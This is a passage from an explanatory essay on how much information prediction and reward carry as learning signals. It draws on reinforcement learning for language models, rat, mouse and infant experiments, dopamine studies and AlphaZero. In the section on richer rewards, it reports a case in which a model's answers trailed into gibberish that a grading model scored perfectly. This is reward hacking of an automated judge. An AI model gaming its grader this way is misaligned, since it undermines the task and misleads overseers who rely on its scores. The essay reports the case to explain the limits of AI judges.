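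LeCun added a warning about the millions of bits: "But these are unreliable bits!" The future is uncertain, so a network cannot learn to predict some of what a video contains. Suppose a duck is equally likely to turn left or right. A network trained to minimize its average error will predict a blurred duck in both places. Its error will be large whichever way the duck turns, and most of that error will be due to chance.

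In *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*, LeCun (2019) used the new name "self-supervised learning" for the sponge but kept the same figures. He still discussed blurry predictions, but he no longer included the warning beside the figures. The new name doesn't make the bits any more reliable.

### Labels and pixels

Graves and Ranzato (2018) compared the number of bits in ImageNet's labels and photographs in their conference tutorial, *Unsupervised Deep Learning*. ImageNet has about 1.28 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. If all the labels are equally common, each one carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and the labels together carry about 12.8 million. At 128 by 128 pixels, with three colours per pixel and 8 bits per colour, each photograph takes up 393,216 bits. The photographs together take up about 500 billion, nearly 40,000 times as many as the labels.

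Graves and Ranzato point out that a network with about 30 million weights can memorise randomly shuffled ImageNet labels. They ask whether it could also memorise random pixels. It couldn't, because at 32 bits per weight it can store less than a billion bits, about one five-hundredth of what it would need. The example also weakens Hinton's argument. The network has more than twice as many weights as there are bits in the labels, yet networks like it classify new photographs well when they learn from the correct labels.

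The pixel count greatly overstates how much a network could usefully learn. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so most of the 393,216 bits are redundant, and much of the rest is useless detail, like the ripples on the pond.

Graves and Ranzato raise a subtler problem, that "not all bits are created equal". A network that already knew a photograph's label could save at most about 10 bits when predicting its pixels, because the label contains no more than that. Recognizing a duck therefore saves a network trained to predict pixels less than 0.003% of the picture's raw bits. It can save far more by predicting the ripples in the water accurately. Yet the label makes a huge difference to the pictures such a network generates.

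Some unsupervised methods avoid this problem by predicting much less. In contrastive predictive coding, which Graves and Ranzato also describe, a network has to distinguish the true continuation of a recording from decoys. With 1,000 candidates, the right answer provides about 10 bits, the same as an ImageNet label. The method still produces useful representations, so the success of unsupervised learning can't depend only on having millions of bits to predict.

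Text contains fewer wasted bits than pictures, but a language model still can't store most of the information in its training text. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord roughly estimates that a token from a typical vocabulary carries at most about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 once a model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 once it has also learned to use the context. Patel calculated in his 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 has room for only 0.07 bits per token of its training text. On these figures, the text offered about 40 times as much information as the model could store.

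### Pass or fail

The information in a pass-or-fail reward depends on how often the learner succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50%. At 1%, a success would provide 6.6 bits, but it hardly ever happens, and each failure provides only 0.014 because the learner expected it. The average is about 0.08. Someone who simply showed the learner the right answer would give it the full 6.6 bits every time.

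| Chance of success | Average bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

The last row roughly describes an untrained language model guessing the next token. This is why nobody would train a language model from scratch using only feedback on whether each guess was right.

Current language models often receive a reward only after writing a long answer. Ord estimates that reasoning models generate more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they get less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. For long software tasks he guesses a million tokens, which means less than a millionth of a bit per token, compared with about 3 bits in pretraining. He stresses that the figures for both kinds of training are upper limits on what a model could learn.

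A 2025 experiment is consistent with this. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared ordinary training, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which freezes them and trains a small set of additional ones. A Llama model tried about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each and received a reward for each correct answer. At 1 bit per attempt, the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Training the smallest LoRA, which had about 3 million weights, worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's weights.

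In supervised learning, by contrast, small LoRAs fell behind once the dataset became too large for them. The comparison is good evidence that reward training makes a model store relatively little. It doesn't confirm the figure of 320,000 bits, because 3 million weights can store much more. Thinking Machines Lab also calculated that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits from its rewards, less than a megabyte.

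Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described the same problem to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw". Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and three are correct. Reinforcement learning then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns before the answer. Useless steps will also turn up in failed attempts, where training can make them less likely, so this error partly corrects itself, but only over many attempts. Karpathy called reinforcement learning "terrible" but said everything before it was much worse, because earlier models could only imitate people.

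A richer reward can carry more information. A score from 0 to 100 can provide up to 6.7 bits, and *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) points out that a comment such as "your guess was too optimistic" can convey much more than "miss". Developers can also score each step of an attempt. But the additional information can be unreliable, because it is difficult to find a reliable judge. Karpathy recalled a case in which one language model graded another's mathematics. The grades suddenly became perfect because the answers trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", which the grader scored at 100%.

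### The same word, with two signals

We can compare the two signals directly by applying both to the same word. Suppose the next word in a text is "duck", and a network gives it probability p. Training adjusts the network's weights along a gradient, written ∇, which records how much a small change in each weight would change some quantity. In prediction, that quantity is log p. By ordinary calculus,

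∇log p = (1/p) × ∇p

Now suppose the network guesses a word at random according to its own probabilities, and gets a reward of 1 if the guess is "duck" and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. The gradient is therefore

∇p = p × ∇log p

which is the prediction gradient multiplied by p. The two gradients point in the same direction, but at p = 0.1 the reward gradient is ten times weaker, and at p = 0.001 it is a thousand times weaker. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, one guess in ten is right and produces the full prediction gradient, and the other nine produce nothing.

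*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation in reverse, showing that ordinary prediction training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/p for the right word. At p = 0.1, a correct guess earns 10, which exactly offsets its rarity.

Reinforcement learning's gradients are weaker than prediction's by a factor that depends on p, so it varies from word to word. If the factor were always ten, developers could make up for it by taking bigger steps. But if one word has a probability of 0.5 and another 0.001, prediction multiplies their ∇p by 2 and 1,000, while reinforcement learning multiplies both by 1. Reinforcement learning therefore gives much less relative weight to whatever the network is worst at.

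*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to whole solutions, with p as the chance that a model solves a problem. It starts from the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

and shows that standard reinforcement learning uses only the first term. The proposed remedy is to average over the successful attempts instead of over all attempts. A problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts then gets the same total weight as one that it solves 50 times. This worked better than standard methods on every model and task in the paper, although it can't help with a problem that the model never solves.

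The two signals also lead to different results when the next word is uncertain. Suppose a sentence continues with "duck" 60% of the time and "goose" 40%. Prediction teaches the network to assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. But if the network is rewarded only for correct guesses and guesses "duck" with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. Reward therefore teaches it to say "duck" every time. That is the right choice for that goal, but the network's output no longer shows how likely "goose" is, which someone might need to know for a different decision.

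The calculation also shows that reinforcement learning doesn't require a goal beyond prediction. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses almost exactly the reward described here. A model reasons before predicting what comes next in a text, and gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) similarly uses the next segment of unlabelled text as the right answer. The weaker signal may be worth accepting because the text doesn't include the reasoning that leads to the next word. Ordinary prediction therefore has no reasoning to copy, but a reward can favour whatever reasoning produced the right word.

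### Fewer bits about more important things

Advocates of reward can accept all these counts and reply that some bits are more useful than others. Ord himself mentions that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, whereas the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of very little use. The theorems about value equivalence gave a similar reason for an agent with limited capacity to ignore what doesn't affect its reward.

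*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author calls speculative, develops this reply. It reports that reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten. If bits per token determined how fast a model learns, reinforcement learning should be far too slow to be practical. The essay explains the speed by arguing that the few bits from a reward all concern the task, while most bits in pretraining concern other things and act as noise.

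Suppose a base model already knows 1,000 ways to approach a problem, and only one of them works reliably. Picking out that one takes about 10 bits, while learning all 1,000 might have taken millions. A user would see those 10 bits of reward turn a useless model into a good one. Reward can therefore look important while providing little information, as we would expect if prediction supplied most of a system's knowledge and reward determined how the system used it.

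The essay's other evidence is weaker. Developers can train a model to predict the text of its own successful attempts, which gives feedback on every token. According to the essay, this works less well than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the feedback on individual tokens obscures the useful signal. But the model wrote those attempts itself, so the only new information is that they succeeded, which is the same pass-or-fail result that a reward provides. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that the average prediction gradient over successful attempts sampled from the current model is ∇p/p, where p is the probability of success. For any one problem, this points in the same direction as the reward gradient. If reinforcement learning does better, it may be because it also learns from failures, or because developers using the prediction method keep training on old attempts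 after the model has changed.

The essay accepts that reward provides too few bits to teach a model language from scratch, and uses this to explain why earlier game-playing agents, which had to learn everything from reward, needed vast amounts of play. Developers now often add a stage in which the model learns to predict examples similar to the intended task, so that it succeeds often enough for reward to be informative.

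Ord is less optimistic about the same facts and expects models to become less general as developers rely more on reward. His reason is that pretraining covers thousands of subjects the developers didn't have in mind, from Ming dynasty politics to fashion, while reward improves models only at the tasks the developers chose. Counting bits can't settle his hypothesis about what models learn, because a small change to a model could affect one skill or many.

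### Learning from more than the reward

LeCun's count for the cherry assumes that an agent learns only from its reward. According to Synced, DeepMind researchers responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, to show that an agent can have many reward signals. The roboticist Pieter Abbeel used the picture in a 2017 talk and gave Hindsight Experience Replay as a practical example. This method treats whatever happened as if the agent had intended it.

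Suppose a robot tries to push a cup to one of 100 squares on a table, and the cup is equally likely to end up on any of them. If it misses, a pass-or-fail reward provides only 0.014 bits, but seeing where the cup went provides 6.6 bits. The robot can relabel the attempt as a success at reaching that square and learn how to get there next time. This method suits tasks in which one goal can easily replace another. It would be less useful in chess, where relabeling losses as successes would mostly teach an agent how to lose.

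Agents can also learn from auxiliary tasks, which are extra tasks that train the same network. Graves and Ranzato describe UNREAL, an agent that learns to change the brightness of different parts of its screen as much as possible and to predict its next reward from three recent frames. They also describe an agent that learns to predict 30 steps ahead while it pursues reward. What the network learns from these tasks, such as how objects move, is meant to help it earn reward too.

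These methods are a good answer to the claim that reinforcement learning must have little information to learn from. But most of the additional information comes from the agent's observations, which supports much of LeCun's point. Predicting 30 steps ahead is self-supervised learning, even if an agent does it while playing a game. Changing the brightness of the screen does involve trial and error, but it serves no goal outside the agent's learning. Sutton would probably not mind, since he already holds that an agent learns its model of the world from all its sensations. In his 2017 slides, LeCun likewise describes an agent that uses predictions to choose actions that serve an objective, and he writes that his cake analogy is "not a jab at RL".

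An agent that acts can choose actions that lead to informative observations, an advantage that LeCun's count leaves out. In a game of twenty questions, each answer provides at most 1 bit, but a player who halves the remaining possibilities with each question can identify one object among about a million. With the same number of answers, a player who guesses one object at a time will almost certainly rule out only twenty objects.

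## Evidence from animals, infants and brains

Counting bits puts an upper limit on what an animal could learn without reward. An experimenter can test what it actually learns by letting it explore before introducing a reward. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik did this with rats in 1930, and psychologists still treat the result as the classic case of learning without reward.

### Rats that already knew the way

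Once a day, Tolman and Honzik put each rat in a maze with 14 junctions, each with a dead end. All three groups were hungry, according to the labels in Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, one never found any, and one found none until day 11.

The rats without food improved somewhat anyway, according to Ormrod's (2008) textbook. The late-fed rats then had their first meal, and Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that by day 12 they were doing as well as the rats that had found food every day. Ormrod adds that they went on to do better. One meal can't have taught them which way to turn at 14 junctions, so they must have learned most of the layout on their earlier runs, when they had little reason to hurry to the end.

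Both sides of the dispute can use this result. The rats learned the maze without food, as advocates of pattern discovery would expect. But they made little use of what they had learned until there was food to reach, as advocates of reward would expect.

Latent learning isn't a perfect case of value-free learning. A hungry rat in a strange place has a good reason to look around, and leaving the maze at the far end may be a small reward in itself. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an older experiment by Karn and Munn that addresses the second possibility. Some rats explored an empty maze for five days, and each run ended when they reached the place where food would later be. Others explored for just as long, but the experimenters took them out from wherever they were. Both groups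 later learned the route to the food better than rats that hadn't explored, so the reward of leaving at the far end can't explain all of the learning. The rats whose runs had ended at the future food site did best.

Menezes and colleagues think the two kinds of exploration produce different maps. The learner in their model keeps a table M, called a successor representation, of how often it expects to visit each place after taking an action, with later visits counting for less. It stores the rewards R separately. The value of taking action a in place s is then

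Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) × R(s′)

where the sum covers every place s′.

Suppose a left turn leads to an empty box in two steps, and each step after the first multiplies a visit by 0.9. The entry in M for the box is then 0.9, and the left turn is worth 0 while the box is empty. If the rat finds food worth 5 in the box, the turn is immediately worth 4.5, and the rat doesn't have to learn the maze again. If the rat had wandered off half the time after turning left, the entry would be 0.45 and the turn would be worth only 2.25. The map therefore depends on how the rat behaved while making it, even though it contains no rewards.

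In simulations, exploration that ended at the future reward site helped later learning more than random exploration or none, as it did in rats. This shows that the simulated mechanism could produce the effect, though rats may use a different one. Menezes and colleagues also designed part of the match into the model. To imitate rats confined in a goal box, they made the agent replay memories of staying at the goal, except in the condition with random exits. The model uses Sutton's temporal-difference learning to predict visits to places instead of reward, so the same rule can learn with or without reward.

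Some of Tolman's other evidence for cognitive maps has been hard to replicate. In 1946 he and his colleagues reported that rats with experience of a roundabout route would choose a path pointing straight at the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026) reviews 12 studies with 46 experiments that tried to repeat this, and only a few succeeded. According to the review, these failures don't challenge the wider theory of cognitive maps. But they make it less certain that rats can work out routes they have never taken, which would be a more impressive generalisation than reusing a familiar maze.

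### Leaves, circles and water

Maze experiments can't show whether reward changes what the brain learns about the things an animal sees. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) recorded from the visual cortex of mice that learned with and without reward.

The researchers held each mouse's head still while it ran on a floating ball, and showed it virtual corridors four metres long. Pieces of large photographs covered the walls, for example of leaves in one corridor and circles in another. A sound played at a random point in each corridor. Once it had played, the task mice could get water, but only in the leaf corridor. After about two weeks, they licked there before any water came. The unrewarded mice ran through the same corridors for similar periods and heard the same sounds, but they got no water there and weren't kept short of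 it. A control group ran past striped gratings instead.

The rewarded training, which Zhong and colleagues call "supervised", is reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because water is a reward rather than a correct answer.

They made 89 recordings in 19 mice, with roughly 20,000 to 90,000 neurons in each recording. For every neuron, they measured how well its activity distinguished the two corridors:

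d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (½σ₁ + ½σ₂)

Here μ is the neuron's average activity in a corridor and σ is how much that activity varies. A neuron that averages 6 among leaves and 5 among circles, with a σ of 2 in both, has a d′ of 0.5. The researchers counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

In the medial visual areas, toward the middle of the brain, the share of selective neurons rose in the four task mice measured before and after training and in the nine unrewarded mice. It didn't change significantly in the three mice that saw gratings, so the pictures probably caused the rise, not just time in virtual reality. The share hardly changed in any group in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes.

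The mice also learned finer distinctions. When the researchers added a second leaf corridor, made from a different part of the same photograph, the task mice generalised and licked there too, but not in a second circle corridor. They never got water in the new leaf corridor, and after about a week they stopped licking there. By then their neurons distinguished the two leaf corridors much better. The same neural change occurred in the unrewarded mice, which had never received water in either corridor.

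Some of the generalisation needed no training. Even in mice new to the corridors, the neurons' response to the second leaf pattern was more like their response to the first than their response to circles. The visual systems of these mice already treated leafy patterns as alike, whether the mice had inherited this tendency or developed it earlier in life.

Reward made a clear difference further forward in the brain, in the anterior visual areas. In the task mice, some neurons there became active in the rewarded corridor and stopped firing when the water arrived. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick. In the new leaf corridor, it was higher on runs when the mouse licked than on runs when it didn't. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a prediction of reward, and they found no similar increase in the unrewarded mice. They describe the anterior areas as changing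 only with reward, but their statistics also show a significant change in the overall selectivity of those areas in the unrewarded mice (P = 0.02).

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether unrewarded exposure helps a mouse learn a task later. Eleven new mice spent ten days running past the textures without reward, seven ran past gratings, and five had no experience of the corridors. All the mice then trained for five days with water as a reward in one of two textured corridors. The mice that already knew the textures learned faster, although all three groups did well by the end.

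The evidence that the textures themselves helped is weaker than the main result. The mice that knew the textures did significantly better than the inexperienced mice on the first two days. They did significantly better than the mice that saw gratings on only one day (P = 0.035), and Zhong and colleagues didn't adjust for multiple comparisons. Getting used to virtual corridors may account for much of the benefit. The brain recordings are better evidence that the textures mattered, since the gratings didn't produce the same changes.

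Comparisons with computer models also suggest that the mouse visual cortex learns unsupervised. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system that self-learns an ecologically-general representation* (2023) compares activity in mouse visual cortex with several kinds of neural network. Networks trained with a self-supervised, contrastive objective matched the mouse activity much better than networks trained on labels. In earlier work on primates, self-supervised and label-trained networks had done about equally well. But a network can resemble the cortex without having learned in the same way, so the comparison is only indirect evidence of how mice learn.

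### Dopamine and surprise

If learning from reward has its own mechanism in the brain, the chemical dopamine is the obvious candidate. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that brief bursts from dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal a reward prediction error, the same error that drives temporal-difference learning:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the reward the animal expects from a situation, r is the reward just received, and γ discounts future reward. Suppose γ is 1 and a sip of juice is worth 1. Unexpected juice gives an error of 1, and the neurons fire. Once a monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the light raises its expectation from 0 to 1, so the neurons fire at the light instead. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and they hardly respond. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1 and their firing dips. Recordings from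 monkeys had shown this pattern, and its close fit with an algorithm from computer science made the theory very influential.

However, V is a single number, so it can represent that something good follows the light, but not that the good thing is juice. If dopamine updates only V, an animal must learn which events follow which in some other way.

Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, tested this with a design their laboratory first used in 2017. Rats learned that a visual cue, A, came before a sound, X. The researchers then presented A together with a new sound, C, again followed by X. Because A already predicted X, X was not surprising, and rats normally learn little about C in this situation. In some rats, the researchers used light to make dopamine neurons fire for one second as X began.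 No food had appeared yet.

Afterwards, the researchers followed X with sugar pellets. When they later played C alone, the rats that had received the bursts spent more time at the food port than when they heard D, a sound with the same history except that the bursts came at an irrelevant time. Rats whose dopamine neurons did not respond to light treated C and D alike. The rats seem to have learned from the bursts that C leads to X, then combined this with what they later learned, that X leads to food.

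The bursts might also have made C valuable in itself, in which case the rats should have been willing to press a lever to hear it. They pressed for X, which had come with food, but no more for C than for D. With only eight rats in each group, the test could have missed a small effect, but a further experiment with 14 in each group supported the same conclusion. After too many pairings of a cue with its partner, rats respond less to the cue, apparently because they come to treat the partner in that sequence as different from the partner alone. If dopamine strengthens links between cues, extra bursts should make the rats reach that point sooner and search less for food, but if it adds value, they should search more. The rats that received the bursts lost the normal tendency to search, which fits dopamine strengthening links.

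Other experiments suggest the same. In 2017 the laboratory also silenced dopamine neurons just as one neutral cue gave way to another, and the rats failed to learn the connection normally. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) found that rats wouldn't work for a cue that had only preceded another neutral cue, even after the second cue had come to predict food. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) used a mild shock in place of food and found that drugs blocking either of two kinds of dopamine receptor weakened rats' learning about pairs of neutral stimuli.

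Dopamine is still relevant to reward, since the rats in the 2020 experiments would press a lever to stimulate the same neurons. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a review, describes dopamine neurons responding to a cue that had never come directly before reward but had been paired with another cue that had. Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018) conclude that the dopamine signal fits the reward account in some circumstances but marks violated expectations more generally. On this view, reward is one of many features of the world that dopamine neurons help an animal predict. Researchers therefore can't assume that learning is about reward just because it depends on dopamine.

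### A kind of learning for each part of the brain

In 1999 Kenji Doya proposed that three parts of the brain specialise in different kinds of learning. The cerebral cortex would specialise in unsupervised learning, guided by the statistics of its input. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, would specialise in reinforcement learning, guided by dopamine. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, would specialise in supervised learning, guided by error signals that arrive through its climbing fibres.

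The cerebellum's teaching signal can come from the senses rather than from another person. If you turn your head and your eyes don't compensate enough, the image slips across the retina, and the direction of the slip shows which way to correct the movement.

Doya's proposal has held up fairly well as a rough guide. The medial areas in Zhong and colleagues' mice behaved much as Doya would expect. So did the auditory cortex of ferrets after experimenters redirected signals from the eyes to it. It came to respond to visual patterns, though not as well as a normal visual cortex. A mechanism that learns from the statistics of whatever input it gets would explain this.

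Brain regions don't divide up the kinds of learning as neatly as Doya's scheme implies. Zhong and colleagues found predictions of reward inside the visual cortex, and in rats dopamine can drive learning about neutral cues as well as about reward. Since dopamine also reaches parts of the cortex, one region can combine several kinds of learning. The scheme is therefore more useful for describing what each structure does best than for deciding which kind of learning produced a particular piece of knowledge.

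### Listening and babbling

Infants can find structure in speech before they know what any of it means. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech made up of four invented words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order without pauses. The only cue to where a word began was how often one syllable followed another. "Bi" was always followed by "da", while "ku" was followed by the first syllable of each of the other three words about a third of the time.

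Afterwards, the infants listened longer to sequences that crossed a word boundary than to the words themselves. Infants often attend longer to what is new, so they had apparently noticed which syllables belonged together. They did this without labels or any reward for finding the words. The experiment is a clear example of value-free pattern discovery, although knowing where a word starts is much less than knowing what it means or how to pronounce it.

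Feedback seems to matter more when infants produce sounds. In 2008 Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade asked mothers to say particular kinds of sounds to their nine-and-a-half-month-old infants. Some mothers spoke just after their infants babbled, and others spoke at times unrelated to the babbling. The infants who got well-timed responses soon changed their babbling to fit the sound pattern of their mothers' speech, such as a consonant followed by a vowel, but the other infants didn't.

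The infants adopted a pattern from their mothers' speech but used it with their own sounds, so neither reward nor copying alone explains the result. In an earlier experiment, published in 2003, Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West found that smiles and touches just after a babble also led to more mature sounds. Those responses contained no speech to copy, so their effect looks more like ordinary reinforcement.

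These experiments count against Gromov's view that learning a first language is a single feat of unsupervised learning. An infant can discover the units of speech by listening, but other people's reactions help her learn to produce them. The comparison is limited because the infants differed in age and the sessions were short. An infant who doesn't change her babbling within a few minutes might still do so after months of listening.

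### Do animals learn from examples?

In his interview with Patel, Sutton said that psychologists know of basic processes in animals for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. He also said that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature, and gave the example of squirrels, which learn about the world without going to school.

The claim that animals learn what follows what, and learn by trial and error, is well supported. Tolman's rats learned what led where, Sharpe and colleagues' rats learned which cue came before which, and Zhong and colleagues' mice learned by trial and error when to lick. But the claim is too strong in denying that animals learn by imitation, because at least some do. A young zebra finch, for example, memorises an adult's song and practises until its own song resembles it.

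Sutton gave a better argument in reply to Patel's suggestion that infants copy their mothers' mouths. An infant may want to make the same sound, he said, but nobody shows her the action that would produce it. Likewise, the finch hears the song it is aiming for but can't see how the adult's muscles move, so it has to find the right movements by practice. A learner can therefore get its target from an example and still need trial and error to reach it.

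The cerebellum is a harder case for Sutton. If Doya is right, it receives errors that indicate how a movement should change, which is instruction by Sutton's own definition. Sutton could reply that the animal is just predicting what it will see and noticing the difference. But that would classify supervised learning without a teacher as a kind of prediction, and his claim would then partly be about what to call this kind of learning.

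Patel also raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic. Nobody could work out alone how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to begin by copying its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of" prediction and trial and error. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

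Experiments on rats and mice can't settle how small an addition copying is to the brain's machinery. Even if it is small, copying might still supply most of what an adult knows about hunting seals. How much people learn by copying matters a great deal for explaining abilities that people have and squirrels lack.

### Is curiosity in the neocortex?

The mouse recordings partly support Kazachenko's view that value-free curiosity belongs mainly to the neocortex, since neurons there learned to distinguish corridors that had never differed in value. But curiosity is a drive to seek out patterns, and the unrewarded mice chose whether to run but not which corridor came next. The experiment therefore shows that the cortex can learn from what it receives, but gives little evidence about whether the mice sought out patterns.

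The rats in Tolman and Honzik's maze chose where to go, but they were hungry and may have been looking for food. A better test would let well-fed animals choose between a place they already know and one with something left to learn, then check whether they still prefer the second place after damage to the neocortex.

The dopamine experiments are a more direct problem for Kazachenko's division of the brain. Learning that one neutral sound follows another involves almost no value, yet it depends on neurons in the midbrain, one of the older structures to which he assigns instinct and conditioning. Mental maps of places also depend heavily on the hippocampus, which lies outside the neocortex. He may therefore be right that animals learn without value but wrong to treat this as a special property of the neocortex.

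### What natural selection chose

Even if mice learn about leaves without a water reward only because brains that do so helped their ancestors reproduce, as an advocate of reward might argue, this doesn't show that the mice themselves learn by pursuing reward. Evolution could have favoured value-free learning because its results were useful, just as it favoured hunger.

None of these mice's ancestors needed to tell one photograph of leaves from another, so what the mice learned in the corridors didn't come from natural selection. The objection would be stronger if selection had also determined what animals can easily learn.

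At least some animals seem to inherit expectations about which events go together. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that then became ill later avoided the flavour but not the lights and clicks, while rats that got an electric shock did the reverse. A general learner with no expectations would have linked both cues to both outcomes. The rats' learning was flexible, but they seem to have inherited a bias that suits a world in which food causes illness and noisy things cause injury.

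The size of the genome limits how much detail natural selection can build into a brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. Spread over Hinton's 10¹⁴ synapses, that is about 1 bit for every 17,000 synapses. Genes therefore can't set most synapses individually, and the detailed knowledge in an adult brain has to come largely from experience. But genes can still specify a great deal with compact rules, just as a short program can draw an elaborate pattern, so a newborn may inherit much more than the ratio of bits to synapses suggests.

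## Systems trained by prediction alone or by reward alone

Experiments on animals never quite isolate one kind of learning, because experimenters can't remove what an animal has inherited and can't easily stop it from wanting things. Engineers have come closer by building some programs that learn from reward without human examples and others that learn to predict without reward. None of these programs relies on its training signal alone, so what we can conclude from them depends heavily on what else their designers had to supply.

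### AlphaZero

The most famous system to learn from reward alone is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It started from random play, given only the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its only reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given at the end of each game.

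AlphaZero has a neural network that looks at a position and produces two things, a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the final result. Before moving, the program searches ahead. It tries out lines of play in simulation, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The share of the search that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. AlphaZero picks its move from π, plays both sides to the end of the game, and then adjusts the network to reduce

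(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result and the sum covers every move. (A further term discourages large weights.)

If the network estimated a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the network gave two moves a probability of 0.5 each but the search gave them 0.7 and 0.3, the second term is 0.69, and it would fall to 0.61 if the network matched the search. Both terms are prediction errors, but as in temporal-difference learning, the predictions aren't value-free, because they concern the reward and the results of the program's own search.

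In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after four hours of training. During training, it rediscovered the 12 chess openings that people play most often. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. Some chess players complained that the match gave Stockfish too little memory and an unusual time limit. DeepMind ran a 1,000-game match under fairer conditions in 2018, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind program at Go by 60 games to 40.

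AlphaZero strongly supports part of the case for reward. *Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, points out that Go researchers had once studied openings, shape, tactics and endgames separately and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned all of these by training to win, along with abilities that nobody had managed to define properly, such as balancing influence against territory. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

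Only the training method is general. DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and the chess network couldn't play Go. By the definition that Legg and Hutter proposed, each network is a specialist.

### What the rules supplied

The rules of chess gave AlphaZero a perfect model of the game, which it could run as often as needed, so it didn't have to learn what happens when a bishop takes a pawn. At about 80,000 positions a second and a minute a move, it could examine nearly five million positions before each move, whereas a squirrel can't try a jump that many times before making it.

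The rules also explain how AlphaZero learned so much from so little reward. A result with three possible values carries at most 1.6 bits, and AlphaZero trained on about 44 million games of chess, so its rewards contained at most 70 million bits, or about 9 megabytes. But its search turned each position into a detailed target for the network, and training used nearly three billion positions. The rules of chess determine, in principle, which moves are best, so AlphaZero only had to compute the consequences of facts it already had. Most of its processors did this work, with 5,000 generating games and only 64 training the network.

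*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) describes MuZero, a later DeepMind agent that isn't given the rules and plans with a model it learns itself. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and also played 57 Atari video games. Its model predicts only the reward, the value of the position and the best move, not what the board or screen will look like, so it is a working example of value equivalence. It still needed an enormous amount of practice in a simulator.

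Ordinary prediction helps when practice is scarce. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero trained on only two hours of play per game. Of its three main changes, the one that made the biggest difference was a form of self-supervised learning, which trained the model to predict a state that matched the network's own summary of the next screen. So reward was enough when experience was plentiful, but less so when it was scarce, as it is for animals.

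### Positions that self-play never reached

A player that learns by playing itself encounters only the positions that its own style leads to. The mathematician Roger Penrose devised a chess position in which a king and a few pawns face a much larger force that can't break through. A person can see that it's a draw, but chess programs tend to rate the larger side as winning. Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on such positions in *Diversifying AI* (2023) and found that it did poorly. They then trained a group of AlphaZero players to play in different styles, and together the group solved twice as many of the hardest puzzles as AlphaZero alone.

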